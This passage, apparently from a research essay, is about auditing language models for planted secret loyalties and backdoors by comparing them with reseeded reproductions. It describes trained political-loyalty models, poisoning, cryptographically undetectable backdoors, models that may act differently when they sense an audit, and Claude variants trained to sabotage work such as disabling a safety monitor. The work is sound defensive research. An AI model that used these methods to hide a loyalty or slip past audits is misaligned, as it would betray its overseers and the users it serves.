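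Any difference matters to a customer who has paid for a particular file of weights, but an honest reseeded run is also a different file, and the KL divergences between seeds show that its probabilities differ too. As the auditors collect more answers, the noise in the MMD shrinks towards zero while the real difference stays the same size, so the test eventually flags the reseeded run. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the auditors need about 400 answers from each model to distinguish 50% from 60%, and about 40,000 to distinguish 50% from 51%.

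Some similarity scores miss some kinds of difference, but Gao and colleagues note that others, called universal kernels, can eventually detect any difference. *AgentProv* (2026) makes the same claim about its own test, which compares the software tools that two models choose to use. Another method, summarised in *DiFR* (2025), takes one answer from the suspect model and typically 100 from a trusted copy, ranks them using the copy's probabilities, and checks whether the suspect's answer is equally likely to fall at any rank. This method too assumes that the two models are identical.

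Auditors can detect differences between seeds without access to the probabilities. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three models, each with a billion weights, on the same 100 billion tokens, changing only the seed. The models got nearly identical scores on ordinary tests. The researchers trained a classifier on a million texts from each model to guess which model wrote a new text. It was right 46.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. A simpler classifier that only counted words did almost as well, at 44.5%.

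For a single text, this is weak evidence. Over 1,000 texts, random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so 46.1% would be more than eight standard deviations too high, and an equality test would easily reject the claim that the models are the same. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a test that distinguishes models with different starting weights when they trained on identical data in an identical order. The test also matches a trained model to its own starting weights, which could help auditors check whether an original started from the recorded seed.

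The gender-bias data include a significant difference between two honest runs. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 more classifiers on each of five pretrained BERTs. One of the five stood out, with a bias score of 0.571 compared with 0.368 for another (p = 0.009). But the standard deviation across seeds was 0.11, so about a fifth of all honest pairs would differ by at least 0.2.

### Testing for a difference larger than the seed spread

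Auditors can instead ask whether the difference exceeds some tolerance, ε. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built such a test for models that developers keep updating. It assumes that

distance between the models' behaviour ≤ ε,

and raises the alarm only if the answers give strong evidence to the contrary. Setting ε to zero turns it back into an equality test.

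Their method works like a series of bets. A scoring program first gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is. A small neural network, trained on the answers so far, then looks for a way to tell the two models' scores apart. The bettor starts with $1 and bets on each new prompt that the network will succeed. After each bet, the test multiplies the money by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

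where b and b′ are the two models' scores and φ is the function that the network has learned. Dividing by e^ε charges the bettor for the tolerated difference. If the models differ by no more than ε, the bettor can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. So if the money does reach $20, the test rejects its assumption at the 0.05 level. At a typical gain of 3% per prompt, this takes about 100 prompts. Auditors can check the total after every prompt and stop whenever they like without causing extra false alarms.

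The test's result depends on the tolerance ε. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model separately on five sets of harmless tasks and compared the toxicity of its answers before and after. When they set ε to 0.0038, the distance that changing the model's sampling settings produces, the test flagged all five fine-tuned models. With larger tolerances, up to 0.076, it flagged fewer. For a test of translation quality, they set ε to 0.0072, the distance that rewording the prompts produces.

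An auditor worried about seeds would instead estimate ε from honest reproductions. If the seed effects follow a bell curve, 95% of honest pairs lie within 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8, seed standard deviations of each other. For the gender-bias score, this gives a tolerance of 0.30 between an original and a single reproduction. With plenty of prompts, the test flags nearly every pair further apart than that, including about 5% of honest pairs. The betting test's 0.05 level covers only the noise in the answers. The false-alarm rate for honest models depends mainly on ε, and an auditor who estimates ε from three reproductions may set it far too low or too high.

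The same idea works with the MMD, which gives a distance as well as a p-value. Gao and colleagues found that one company's version of Llama-3 8B was 0.03 away from the published model, about as far as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Auditors could compute the MMD between every pair of honest reproductions, then check whether the original is further from them than they are from each other.

If neither kind of test detects a difference, the original may still lie outside the tolerance, because a test with too few prompts can miss a real difference. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the models differ by more than a chosen margin, and rejects it only on strong evidence that they are closer. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops such tests with the MMD, for cases where researchers can only draw samples from the two sources they are comparing. A regulator who wants a developer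 to demonstrate that its model matches a reproduction would need an equivalence test.

All these tests compare typical behaviour over a set of prompts. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed to find highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which may not appear in general testing.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

Most of the calculations so far treat prompts as interchangeable and rely on simple formulas. Real tests can have few questions and complicated scores, such as a correlation across 60 occupations. Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap for this situation. It estimates how uncertain a procedure's average score is by resampling the data.

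Imagine a table of results with a column for each pretraining seed and a row for each test question. The method has four steps:

1. Draw as many columns as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some seeds appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Draw rows in the same way.
3. Compute the average score over the seeds and questions drawn.
4. Repeat this, for example 1,000 times, and see how much the result varies.

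With three seeds A, B and C, one draw might be A, A and C. If B is unusual, the average changes noticeably whenever B is missing or appears twice, so the variation between draws reflects the differences between seeds. Resampling the rows makes the variation reflect differences between questions too. If each pretraining seed has several fine-tuned models, the method averages over them in every draw.

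The method can be used in three ways. The fixed-baseline design compares a procedure's average with a single number, such as the score of one existing model. The paired design compares each pretrained model with a modified version of itself, using the same draw of seeds for both. The unpaired design compares two separate groups of models, drawing the seeds for each group independently.

They used the paired design to test a treatment for gender bias. They continued pretraining all 25 BERTs for 50,000 steps on text with "he", "she" and similar pronouns randomly swapped. The average bias score fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), and accuracy barely changed. (The 0.423 is an average over the resampled tables, so it differs slightly from the plain average of 0.45.) Scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before treatment and from 0.0 to 0.4 afterwards. Although these ranges overlap, most individual models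 improved.

They used the unpaired design to test whether it is better to train on the swapped text from the beginning. They pretrained 25 new BERTs on it and compared them with the 25 treated ones. The new models' average bias was lower by 0.064, but the p-value was 0.132, so chance could explain the difference. The paired and unpaired experiments compared different interventions, and the second effect may be smaller, so their results don't show that pairing turned a weak result into a strong one.

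Pairing makes a test more sensitive when a model's score before a change predicts its score afterwards. For two unrelated groups of 25 models whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.11, the difference between the group averages has a standard deviation of 0.031. If the scores are paired and have a correlation of 0.8, this falls to 0.014, because subtracting one score in each pair from the other removes most of the seed effect.

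The unpaired experiment also shows why the method has to resample both seeds and questions. When Sellam and colleagues resampled both, the p-value was 0.132. It fell to 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds and to 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, so an auditor who ignored either source of chance would have been too confident.

Auditors could easily misread the result of the fixed-baseline design, which seems well suited to comparing one original with many reproductions. The design estimates the procedure's average, and that estimate becomes more precise with every reproduction. With 25 reproductions and a standard deviation of 0.11, the 95% interval for the average bias is about 0.45 ± 0.045. Around two-thirds of models trained with the same procedure fall outside that interval. To judge a single original, the auditors need the much wider range for one further run, which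 was 0.45 ± 0.23. Sellam and colleagues advise caution with this design because a single model doesn't show how much results vary under the procedure that produced it.

### A false alarm with the original BERT

Sellam and colleagues also compared their 25 BERT reproductions with the widely used original, which Google released in 2018. On some tests, the original fell outside the range of the reproductions.

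On most of the ten tasks, the public model's score fell within the range of the 25 reproductions' scores. It beat all 25 on a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, but did worse than the reproductions on SQuAD, in which a model answers questions about a passage. On SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions the passage doesn't answer, the Multi-Bootstrap put the reproductions' average score 1.9 to 2.9 points above the public model's (p < 0.001).

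A model trained in exactly the same way as the reproductions would rank first or last among the 26 models on about one task in 13. Over ten tasks, this would happen 0.8 times on average, so a single such result would be weak evidence that the original was trained differently. The SQuAD gap is harder to attribute to chance because it is large and has a very low p-value. An auditor who knew nothing else might have concluded that someone had tampered with the public model.

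The retraining procedure differed from the original. Google's exact training text was no longer available, so the researchers used a newer collection that others had gathered by the same method. They also trained for two million steps instead of one million, and used long passages from the start, whereas the original recipe used short ones for the first 90% of training.

Training details such as the number of steps can matter more than the seed. In a paired test with just five seeds, training for two million steps instead of one million raised accuracy on the sentence-inference task MNLI from 83.7% to 84.4% (p < 0.001). The researchers could not find one setting that matched the public model on every task. With one million steps, their models matched it on SQuAD but did worse on a collection of other language tasks. With two million, they matched it on that collection but did better on SQuAD.

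A rank test or a prediction range assumes that the original came from the same procedure as the reproductions. A low p-value is evidence against that assumption, but it doesn't distinguish tampering from a lost dataset or an unrecorded setting. Even a team at the company that made BERT could not match every result when it tried to reproduce the model. A second team auditing a much more complicated model is likely to have more missing data or settings in its records.

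## Looking for loyalties that are weak or rarely active

Even with complete records, auditors can miss a secret loyalty because it barely changes the scores they measure. Suppose a loyalty's activation condition holds for a share q of the test prompts, and on those prompts the loyalty raises the rate of some behaviour from b to a. The average over all prompts then rises by

q × (a − b).

A weak loyalty might affect every conversation but raise the rate by only 3 percentage points, and auditors can miss it because honest runs differ by as much. A strong loyalty might raise the rate from 0% to 70% but in only one conversation in a million, which moves the average by 0.00007 percentage points. Auditors miss it because they never ask a question that activates it.

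### A weak loyalty that is always active

In a hypothetical case, an insider has trained a model to recommend a certain company's products slightly too often. Honest runs recommend them in 20% of relevant answers on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across seeds, and the insider has added 3 points. The auditors train five reproductions and use enough prompts to make sampling error negligible. If they also observe a standard deviation of 2 points, the formula for one further honest run puts the alarm threshold at 2.78 × 2 × √1.2, or about 6 points from the reproductions' average, so the 3-point increase will usually go undetected.

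The table shows how often the auditors would raise the alarm for tilts of different sizes. The middle column allows for the error in estimating the seed spread from only five runs.

| Tilt added by the insider | Alarm with 5 reproductions | Alarm with unlimited reproductions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 3 points | 18% | 32% |
| 6 points | 55% | 85% |
| 10 points | 92% | Over 99% |

A 3-point tilt could still be worth a lot to the company. If the model answers ten million relevant questions a month, the tilt adds 300,000 recommendations. If the insider merely picked the most favourable of several honest runs, there is also no tampering to find.

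Auditors have a better chance of finding such a loyalty if they suspect a particular principal. The essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that only a limited number of governments, companies and powerful individuals are plausible principals, so defenders could build a set of tests for each of the most worrying ones. The tests would cover many kinds of situation and look for favouritism towards that principal that exceeds the random variation in the model's attitudes to other actors.

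Suppose the insider's tilt adds 3 points to each of 16 behaviours that favour the company. If the seed affects each behaviour independently, the standard deviation of their average is 2/√16, or 0.5 points, and the alarm threshold falls to about 1.5. The auditors would then probably notice the tilt. But a seed that makes a model like a company's phones may also make it like the company's laptops. If the seed effects have a correlation of ρ with each other, the standard deviation of the average over k behaviours is

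2 × √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/k ).

With ρ = 0.3 and k = 16, this is 1.2 points, and the threshold is about 3.6. The 3-point tilt would again go undetected more than half the time.

Some broad favouritism is obvious without any reproductions. Kwon and colleagues mention a model that consulted one individual's views. According to Forethought, this was xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, and the individual was Elon Musk. xAI said that it had not intended this and that the behaviour came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. People could spot it because the model looked up a named person's opinions. A slightly higher rate of favourable answers would not be visible in any single conversation.

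### A strong loyalty that rarely activates

A narrow loyalty can change a model's ordinary behaviour very little, as Lamerton and Roger showed by training models to favour a politician. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, each on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. In some conversations, the model showed the loyalty by encouraging the politician's extreme supporters to act. In the others, the user either had no extreme intent or wanted to help a different politician, and the model refused.

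The models learned from the refusals when to stay inactive. For comparison, the researchers trained another 7-billion-weight model without the refusals. It learned a cruder loyalty, which also activated in 19% of conversations about other politicians, most often those who resembled the principal, and in 39% of conversations in which the user wanted to act against the principal.

During training, Lamerton and Roger also penalised the models for departing from their parent model's next-word probabilities on ordinary chats. An insider who expected the deployed model to be compared with a reproduction could do the same.

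The researchers tested the models on new conversations written by an AI model that had not written any of the training data. Another AI model judged whether the loyalty had activated. It agreed with the researchers on 45 of the 50 conversations they checked by hand, and its five errors were all false positives.

| Model | Activated when it should | Stayed inactive without the condition | Stayed inactive for other politicians | KL divergence from parent, nats per token |
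|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% | 0.0019 |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0043 |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 0.0040 |
| 7 billion, trained without refusals | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% | 0.0052 |

The KL divergences are tiny. Kishino and colleagues measured a distance of roughly 0.3 nats per token between Pythia models with different seeds, about 70 times the largest figure for the three main models. The comparison is rough, because the Pythia models are different and mostly smaller, and the researchers used different text. The Pythia models also came from separate pretraining runs, whereas each loyal model inherited its parent's weights, so two honest fine-tunings of the same parent would probably be much closer than 0.3. But if a second team repeated pretraining with a new seed, the divergence on ordinary chats would be about the same with or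 without a loyalty like this one.

The loyalty also persisted when poisoned conversations made up a smaller share of the fine-tuning data. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-weight models with shares of 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125%, using ordinary chats for the rest. They kept the number of times each model was trained on a poisoned conversation roughly constant. The loyalty activated in 56% to 65% of the conversations where it should have. The KL divergence from the parent rose to between 0.021 and 0.024, still less than a tenth of the distance between Pythia seeds.

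A password backdoor is much easier to teach than a narrow loyalty. With the same training setup, the researchers taught a model to declare its love for the politician whenever it saw a fixed phrase about a sunset. The backdoor worked every time after 896 training examples, while the narrow loyalty required the full set of about 60,000. Partway through training, the model also declared its love on 21% of prompts without the phrase, which any comparison would have revealed. By 16,000 examples, that had fallen to 1%. An insider who stops training too early may therefore leave a backdoor that is easy to find.

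### Auditing the loyal models

Lamerton and Roger tested how much auditors would need to know to find the loyalty. At the lowest level, the auditors knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At higher levels, they also knew about secret loyalties in general, then either the activation condition or the principal, and finally both.

At each level, the auditors used five simple techniques, such as asking the model directly about its loyalty or writing the beginning of its answer and letting it continue. Each technique produced 30 answers per model. The auditors detected the loyalty in none of the answers until they knew the principal, even when they knew the activation condition. Once they knew the principal, they detected it in 0% to 17% of answers, depending on the model and technique.

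The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. Its scores did not reliably separate the loyal models from their parents until the researchers told it both the condition and the principal. Petri then drew out the loyal behaviour in 40% of 20 conversations with the 1.5-billion-weight model, 50% with the 7-billion-weight model and 40% with the 32-billion-weight model.

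However, the untrained 1.5-billion-weight parent looked loyal in 70% of its conversations. Such a small model probably goes along with extreme requests, whichever politician they favour. With only 20 conversations each, the difference from the trained model's 40% could be chance, but an auditor who compared the two rates would have found no sign that the trained model was the one with the loyalty. Comparisons with a reproduction can mislead in the same way, since an honest model can produce the same harmful answers for an unrelated reason.

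Changing the politician's name helps to separate a loyalty from general willingness. Lamerton and Roger gave the simple techniques full knowledge of the condition and tried five principals on the 7-billion-weight model. They detected a loyalty to the real principal in nine of 50 answers (18%), and to each of the four other politicians in two to four (4% to 8%). With so few answers, the uncertainty ranges overlap. Petri's scores also separated the real principal from the others on three of four measures. These tests compare a model with itself, so they don't need a reproduction, but the auditors must already know whom and what to ask about.

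Reading the training data worked much better than questioning the models. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, 100 random conversations from each of the diluted datasets and asked it to rate how concerning each one was. When 12.5% of the data were poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% one of three. A person would have had to read only a few of these to find one in which the model encouraged political violence.

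This success depended on blatant examples that made up a large share of the data. A random sample of 100 documents would almost never include one of the 250 poisoned documents that can compromise a pretraining run. If an insider left the poisoned examples out of the records, the auditors would have to compare the original model with a reproduction and find a prompt that reveals the difference.

### The cost of searching

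Suppose that one ordinary prompt in a million meets the activation condition, and that the loyalty activates on 70% of those, as in Lamerton and Roger's models. The chance that N random prompts include at least one activation is

1 − (1 − 0.7 × 10⁻⁶)ᴺ.

This reaches 95% at about 4.3 million prompts. At a cent per answer, those prompts would cost $43,000, far less than a single reproduction of a frontier model. In a deployment with ten million conversations a day, the condition would occur about ten times a day.

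Recognising an activation is harder than producing one. If two honest models disagree on 5% of prompts, running 4.3 million prompts through the deployed model and a reproduction would give about 215,000 innocent differences and around three activations. The auditors would therefore need a second filter, such as an AI model that flags seriously harmful answers. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the deployed model's harmless answers, people would have about 430 false positives to read. The auditors could also run the flagged prompts through the reproductions and set aside those on which every model gives the same harmful answer.

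The cost depends almost entirely on how well the auditors choose their prompts:

| Share of prompts that meet the condition | Prompts for a 95% chance of an activation |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 430 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 43,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 4.3 billion |

An auditor who guesses that the condition involves political extremism could write prompts about it and move from the third row to the first. Guessing this way won't work for a random 20-letter password, because there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities and nothing about the model's task makes one more likely than another.

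Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of a plausible principal and a plausible activation condition. With 200 principals, 500 conditions and 20 conversations per pair, this would take two million conversations. They consider this brute-force search impractical for even a moderately broad range of possibilities, and recommend starting with the most likely threats. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that testing a suspected password takes one prompt, whereas testing for loyalty to a particular government takes many different situations and some way to tell favouritism from noise.

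Even the right combination of condition and principal can fail to activate a loyalty. When Petri was given both, it got three activations in 20 conversations with the model trained on 6.25% poisoned data, and none in 20 with each of the other two diluted models. Yet these models had activated in more than half of the researchers' own test conversations. The loyalty Lamerton and Roger trained into the models worked best in conversations resembling its training data, and Petri's conversations were apparently too different.

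A more capable model might also deliberately avoid acting on its loyalty during an audit. Lamerton and Roger told some of their auditors that the condition for activation included evidence that the situation was real and not a researcher's probe. If a model can tell the two apart, its loyalty will activate less often in an audit than in deployment, so the calculation above would underestimate the number of prompts needed. Prompts from real conversations would reduce this problem, though they may contain private information.

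### When a few activations are enough

Once auditors have seen a loyalty activate, they may not need to worry much about variation between seeds. Honest models all recommend some companies' products more than others, so a slightly higher rate of recommending one company proves little. But honest models almost never help extremists on behalf of one particular politician while refusing the same requests on behalf of everyone else. If a model does this repeatedly, even a few conversations are strong evidence of a loyalty.

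Suppose, for example, that before testing, the auditors put the chance of a planted loyalty at 1 in 1,000. They then find that the original model selectively helps one politician's violent supporters. If a model with the planted loyalty would certainly show this pattern, but only 1 in 100,000 training runs without tampering would produce it, the finding multiplies the odds of tampering by 100,000, to about 100 to 1 in favour.

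Suppose the auditors had instead used five reproductions to look for the 3-point tilt, and the alarm went off. The alarm goes off for 18% of models with the tilt and 5% of untampered ones, so it multiplies the odds of tampering by only 3.6, raising the chance from 0.1% to about 0.4%.

The reproductions could not establish the figure of one honest run in 100,000. Even if five reproductions all refuse, as many as 45% of honest runs might still show the behaviour, at the usual 95% confidence level. Auditors would have to rely on wider experience with honest models, and on the absence of anything in the recipe that would teach a model to favour this politician. The reproductions are still a useful check on that judgement. If one of them shows the behaviour, something in the shared recipe or data is probably responsible. That could be a poisoned dataset or an innocent side effect, and the auditors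 should look at the data next. If none of them does, a change that the records don't mention is the more likely explanation.

Apparent signs of a loyalty need careful confirmation. Lamerton and Roger's automatic judge flagged 106 answers from the simple techniques as revealing the loyalty, but the researchers read them and found that only 71 did. Models under pressure to confess also often invent a hidden loyalty that nobody trained into them. It is therefore better to observe the behaviour itself, check that it recurs with new wording, and try the same request with other politicians' names. Changing the names would help to clear a model like the 1.5-billion-weight parent if the model helped extremists regardless of which politician they supported.

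### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these searches assume that auditors could find an activating prompt with enough effort or luck. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can make this impossible for classifiers, such as a program that approves or rejects loan applications.

Their construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a matching public key. The attacker adds a signature check to an untampered classifier h. The backdoored classifier treats part of each input x as a possible signature of the rest:

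- if the signature is valid, it gives whatever answer the attacker has requested in the input;
- otherwise, it gives the same answer as h.

To get a loan, an accomplice changes a few small details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that they form a valid signature. Every other applicant gets the same decision as before.

The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they do, and their existence makes secure digital signatures possible. Under this assumption, an attacker can backdoor the result of any training procedure so that no efficient tester has more than a negligible chance of finding an input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. The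 two versions differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so finding such an input would mean forging a signature.

The theorem holds even when the tester can query both the backdoored and clean versions, so an honest reproduction would not help an auditor who only compares answers, even if it were a perfect copy of the clean model. A reseeded run helps even less, because its answers differ from the original's on many ordinary inputs for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. A replay would expose the backdoor if the auditors compared weights, since the clean model has no signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check from someone who examines the model's internals.

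They also proved a stronger result for a much simpler kind of network, in which training sets only the final layer and the earlier weights keep their random starting values. The attacker follows the training procedure honestly but draws those random values from a slightly different distribution, with a hidden pattern that serves as the key. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers think, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from one without the backdoor, even with access to all the weights and the training data.

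Reproductions don't help here either. An auditor with the training data and procedure can already train honest models, so the theorem still applies when the auditor compares the suspect network with as many reseeded runs as is practical. A replay that copies the attacker's starting values would reproduce the backdoor exactly. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor supply the randomness, or that several parties generate it together. The auditor could then use a replay to check that the developer used that randomness. Computing the seed from the training data, as Choi and colleagues proposed, would have a similar effect.

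The theorems are a limited guide to secret loyalties. The stronger one covers networks with a single hidden layer, not language models, which change all their weights in training. The signature construction is more general, but it protects only backdoors that need a key. A loyalty meant to help any army officer who plans a coup must activate for people who don't know the key, so auditors could in principle trigger it too.

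The insider also needs a way to put the signature check into the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that poisoned training data cannot do this if the secret rule affects only the examples' labels, meaning the responses that the model learns to give. Kaneko argues that if a model can learn from a set of labelled examples which inputs should activate the backdoor, a defender with an equally large set can run the same training and learn it too. Such poisoning therefore cannot teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

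Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this. The attacker could install the backdoor and the defender could reconstruct it when the secret was a single position in the input, but both did no better than chance when it was a cryptographic key. An insider who wants cryptographic protection would therefore need to edit the weights directly or tamper with something else in training, such as the random numbers.

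If a backdoor does come from poisoned labels, the result gives auditors a way to recognise more activating prompts once they have found some. They can do this by training a model on prompts that do and do not activate the backdoor. Kaneko assumes, however, that the defender already has representative examples of both kinds. The proof does not show how to find the first activating prompt, and an attacker can make such prompts very rare.

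## Making the comparison more sensitive

Most secret loyalties would not have a cryptographic key to protect them, so auditors have a chance of finding them. Auditors can improve that chance by choosing their questions more carefully, without training more models.

### Comparing similar principals

Suppose the auditors suspect that the original model favours one phone company. They could measure how often it recommends that company's phones to users who ask about them, and compare this rate with the reproductions' rates. A matched contrast uses the same questions about several similar companies as well:

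contrast = rate for the suspected company − average rate for the others

The auditors compute the contrast separately for each model and check whether the original model's contrast is unusual. If an honest run produces a model that is more positive about phones in general, all its rates rise together and its contrast stays the same.

How much of the seed spread this removes depends on how closely the rates move together. Let σ be the standard deviation of each company's rate across seeds, ρ the correlation across seeds between any two companies' rates, and k the number of comparison companies. The standard deviation of the contrast is then

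σ × √( (1 − ρ)(1 + 1/k) ).

The table applies this to the earlier example of a 3-point tilt, with a seed standard deviation of 2 points, five reproductions and four comparison companies.

| Method | Standard deviation across seeds | Chance of detecting the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for the suspected company alone | 2.0 points | 18% |
| Contrast, ρ = 0 | 2.2 points | 16% |
| Contrast, ρ = 0.5 | 1.6 points | 27% |
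| Contrast, ρ = 0.8 | 1.0 points | 55% |
| Contrast, ρ = 0.95 | 0.5 points | 98% |

With four comparison companies, the contrast helps only if ρ is above 0.2. Below that, subtracting the other companies' rates adds more noise than it removes.

Seeds also change what a model associates with a particular company or group, and a contrast does not cancel that variation. The gender-bias scores of the 25 BERTs are already contrasts, since they measure how differently each model treats men and women, and they still varied widely. Auditors therefore have to measure how much the contrast varies across the reproductions they already have.

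Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, used a contrast of this kind to check a hidden objective that they had trained into a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The objective was to do whatever the model believed reward models score highly, even if users would not like it. Reward models are programs that imitate human raters by scoring a language model's answers during fine-tuning. The researchers showed the model a news article about a newly discovered quirk of reward models, such as a preference for the word "riveting", and measured how often its answer to an unrelated question followed the quirk. They then attributed the same quirks to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers and language learners, and subtracted the average rate for these four groups. This ruled out the explanation that the model had simply become more suggestible.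 The contrast was close to zero in the original Haiku and rose during the training that planted the objective.

But it also rose, though less on average, in a version trained without the documents describing reward models' supposed flaws. The researchers could not explain why. Even a well-matched contrast can change for reasons that have little to do with the loyalty an auditor is looking for.

The comparison group also has to differ enough from the principal. The loyalty of Lamerton and Roger's cruder model extended to similar politicians, so subtracting those politicians' rates would have hidden part of the effect.

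### Estimating the spread from small models

Auditors who can afford only one full-sized reproduction might train many small models, measure how much the results vary across seeds, and extrapolate that spread to the large model. If they know the spread, they can set a stricter limit with one reproduction than they could with three reproductions and no outside information, although the spread itself is no smaller.

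The extrapolation is valid only if the small models show the behaviour at all. A model with 14 million weights cannot give a minister's aide coherent advice, so the loyalty of that advice will differ little between seeds. The small models also need the same kinds of data and fine-tuning as the large one, and the spread between seeds must change regularly with size. The evidence for such a regular change is mixed. Larger models converged faster in the experiments by Fehlauer and colleagues, but Chang and colleagues found no clear trend in refusals.

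Rare bad runs also make the comparison harder. In the experiments by van der Wal and colleagues, two runs had loss spikes, and both were among the ten runs with the largest models. An auditor who had seen only the 40 runs with smaller models would have had no reason to expect the spikes.

Extrapolating the standard deviation from small models to large ones would leave a lot of uncertainty even if the trend were perfectly regular. Suppose the auditors train ten models at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, and the standard deviation changes by the same factor each time the size doubles. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter. At 95% confidence, the extrapolated value could be wrong by a factor of about 2.4 in either direction for a model with 7 billion weights, and by a factor of about 5 for one with 410 billion. In the larger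 model, if the estimate were 2 points, the true value could be anywhere from 0.4 to 10. If the true standard deviation is twice the estimate, a test designed to flag 5% of honest originals will flag 33% of them.

Auditors can reduce this problem by extrapolating less. They could repeat the fine-tuning many times on the full-sized pretrained model to measure directly how much of the spread comes from fine-tuning seeds. They would then need small models only to estimate the part that comes from pretraining. They could also test the extrapolation by predicting the spread at an intermediate model size and then measuring it.

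### Automated auditors

A good estimate of the spread helps only with behaviours that someone thought to measure. AI agents can look for others by holding many conversations with a suspect model, and they could use a reproduction as a control.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested how well agents do without a control. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each behaviour, they combined two methods of planting it with two of teaching the model to conceal it, which gave 56 models. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. They counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right, and ran 16 investigations for each model and set of tools.

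With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The most useful additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many fragments of text, without chat formatting, for the suspect model to continue. Results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the suspect model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% when they had used documents describing the behaviour and the weaker concealment training, but 22.2% when they had used sample conversations and the stronger concealment training.

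One planted behaviour resembled a narrow loyalty, in which the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by talking to the model. It did much better with a tool that made the suspect model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model then invented users who worked at Anthropic. Among models with this behaviour and the weaker concealment training, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 investigations of one and 14 of 16 of another.

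None of the 13 sets of tools included an unaltered Llama for comparison. One might have helped, because the original Llama has quirks that an agent can mistake for planted ones. But comparisons can also mislead an agent. One tool paired each of the model's answers with a second answer, given while the tool pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on the differences between answers. A reseeded reproduction would also give an agent many differences to pursue that are real but caused only by the random seed.

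Human auditors have also worked mostly without a control. Marks and colleagues gave their altered Haiku to four teams who knew nothing about its training, under rules that restricted the use of other models. The three teams that had the weights and samples of the training data found the hidden objective, after 1.5, 10 and 31 hours of researchers' time. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed after more than 70 hours.

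The successful teams all succeeded by finding documents about reward models, which made up one in 10,000 pretraining samples. If an insider had left such documents out of the records, auditors would have lost their most important clue and had more need for a reproduction.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes agents that attempted similar tasks. An investigator agent solved the hidden-objective game in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another program combined the findings of many agents. A second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had described to it, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Automated testing therefore worked well with a known target and clean models for comparison, but finding an unknown target was much harder.

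Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, made a comparison closer to the one an auditor would make with a reproduction. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor. They mixed these with two harmless models, one of which was the model the other four were derived from. An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversations per audit. A human auditor who did not know which models were which had two hours to study the results and identified all five correctly.

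The agent's own report and average scores revealed only one saboteur. The other two had sabotaged some tasks quite openly, but their average scores didn't stand out because the harmless models also misbehaved in various erratic ways. The human found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Auditors looking for a strong but rare loyalty should therefore compare each model's worst conversations as well as the averages.

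The experiment also shows why the control has to be closely matched. All five models scored worse than the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an auditor who compared them only with that release might have suspected the two harmless models as well.

Treutlein and colleagues also used a matched contrast to check their saboteurs. An AI judge looking for subtle flaws found some in every model's work, including that of the harmless models. But on questions that two of the saboteurs had never trained on, the gap between flaws in Anthropic-related work and flaws in other work was larger for those two than for their parent model.

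| Audit | Result | Clean model available to the auditor? |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues, 56 models | 35.5% success with conversation, 58.0% with the best tool | No |
| Marks and colleagues, four human teams | Three succeeded, all with weights and data | No |
| Anthropic's test-writing agent | 88% of runs told altered from unaltered models | Yes, with the behaviour already known |
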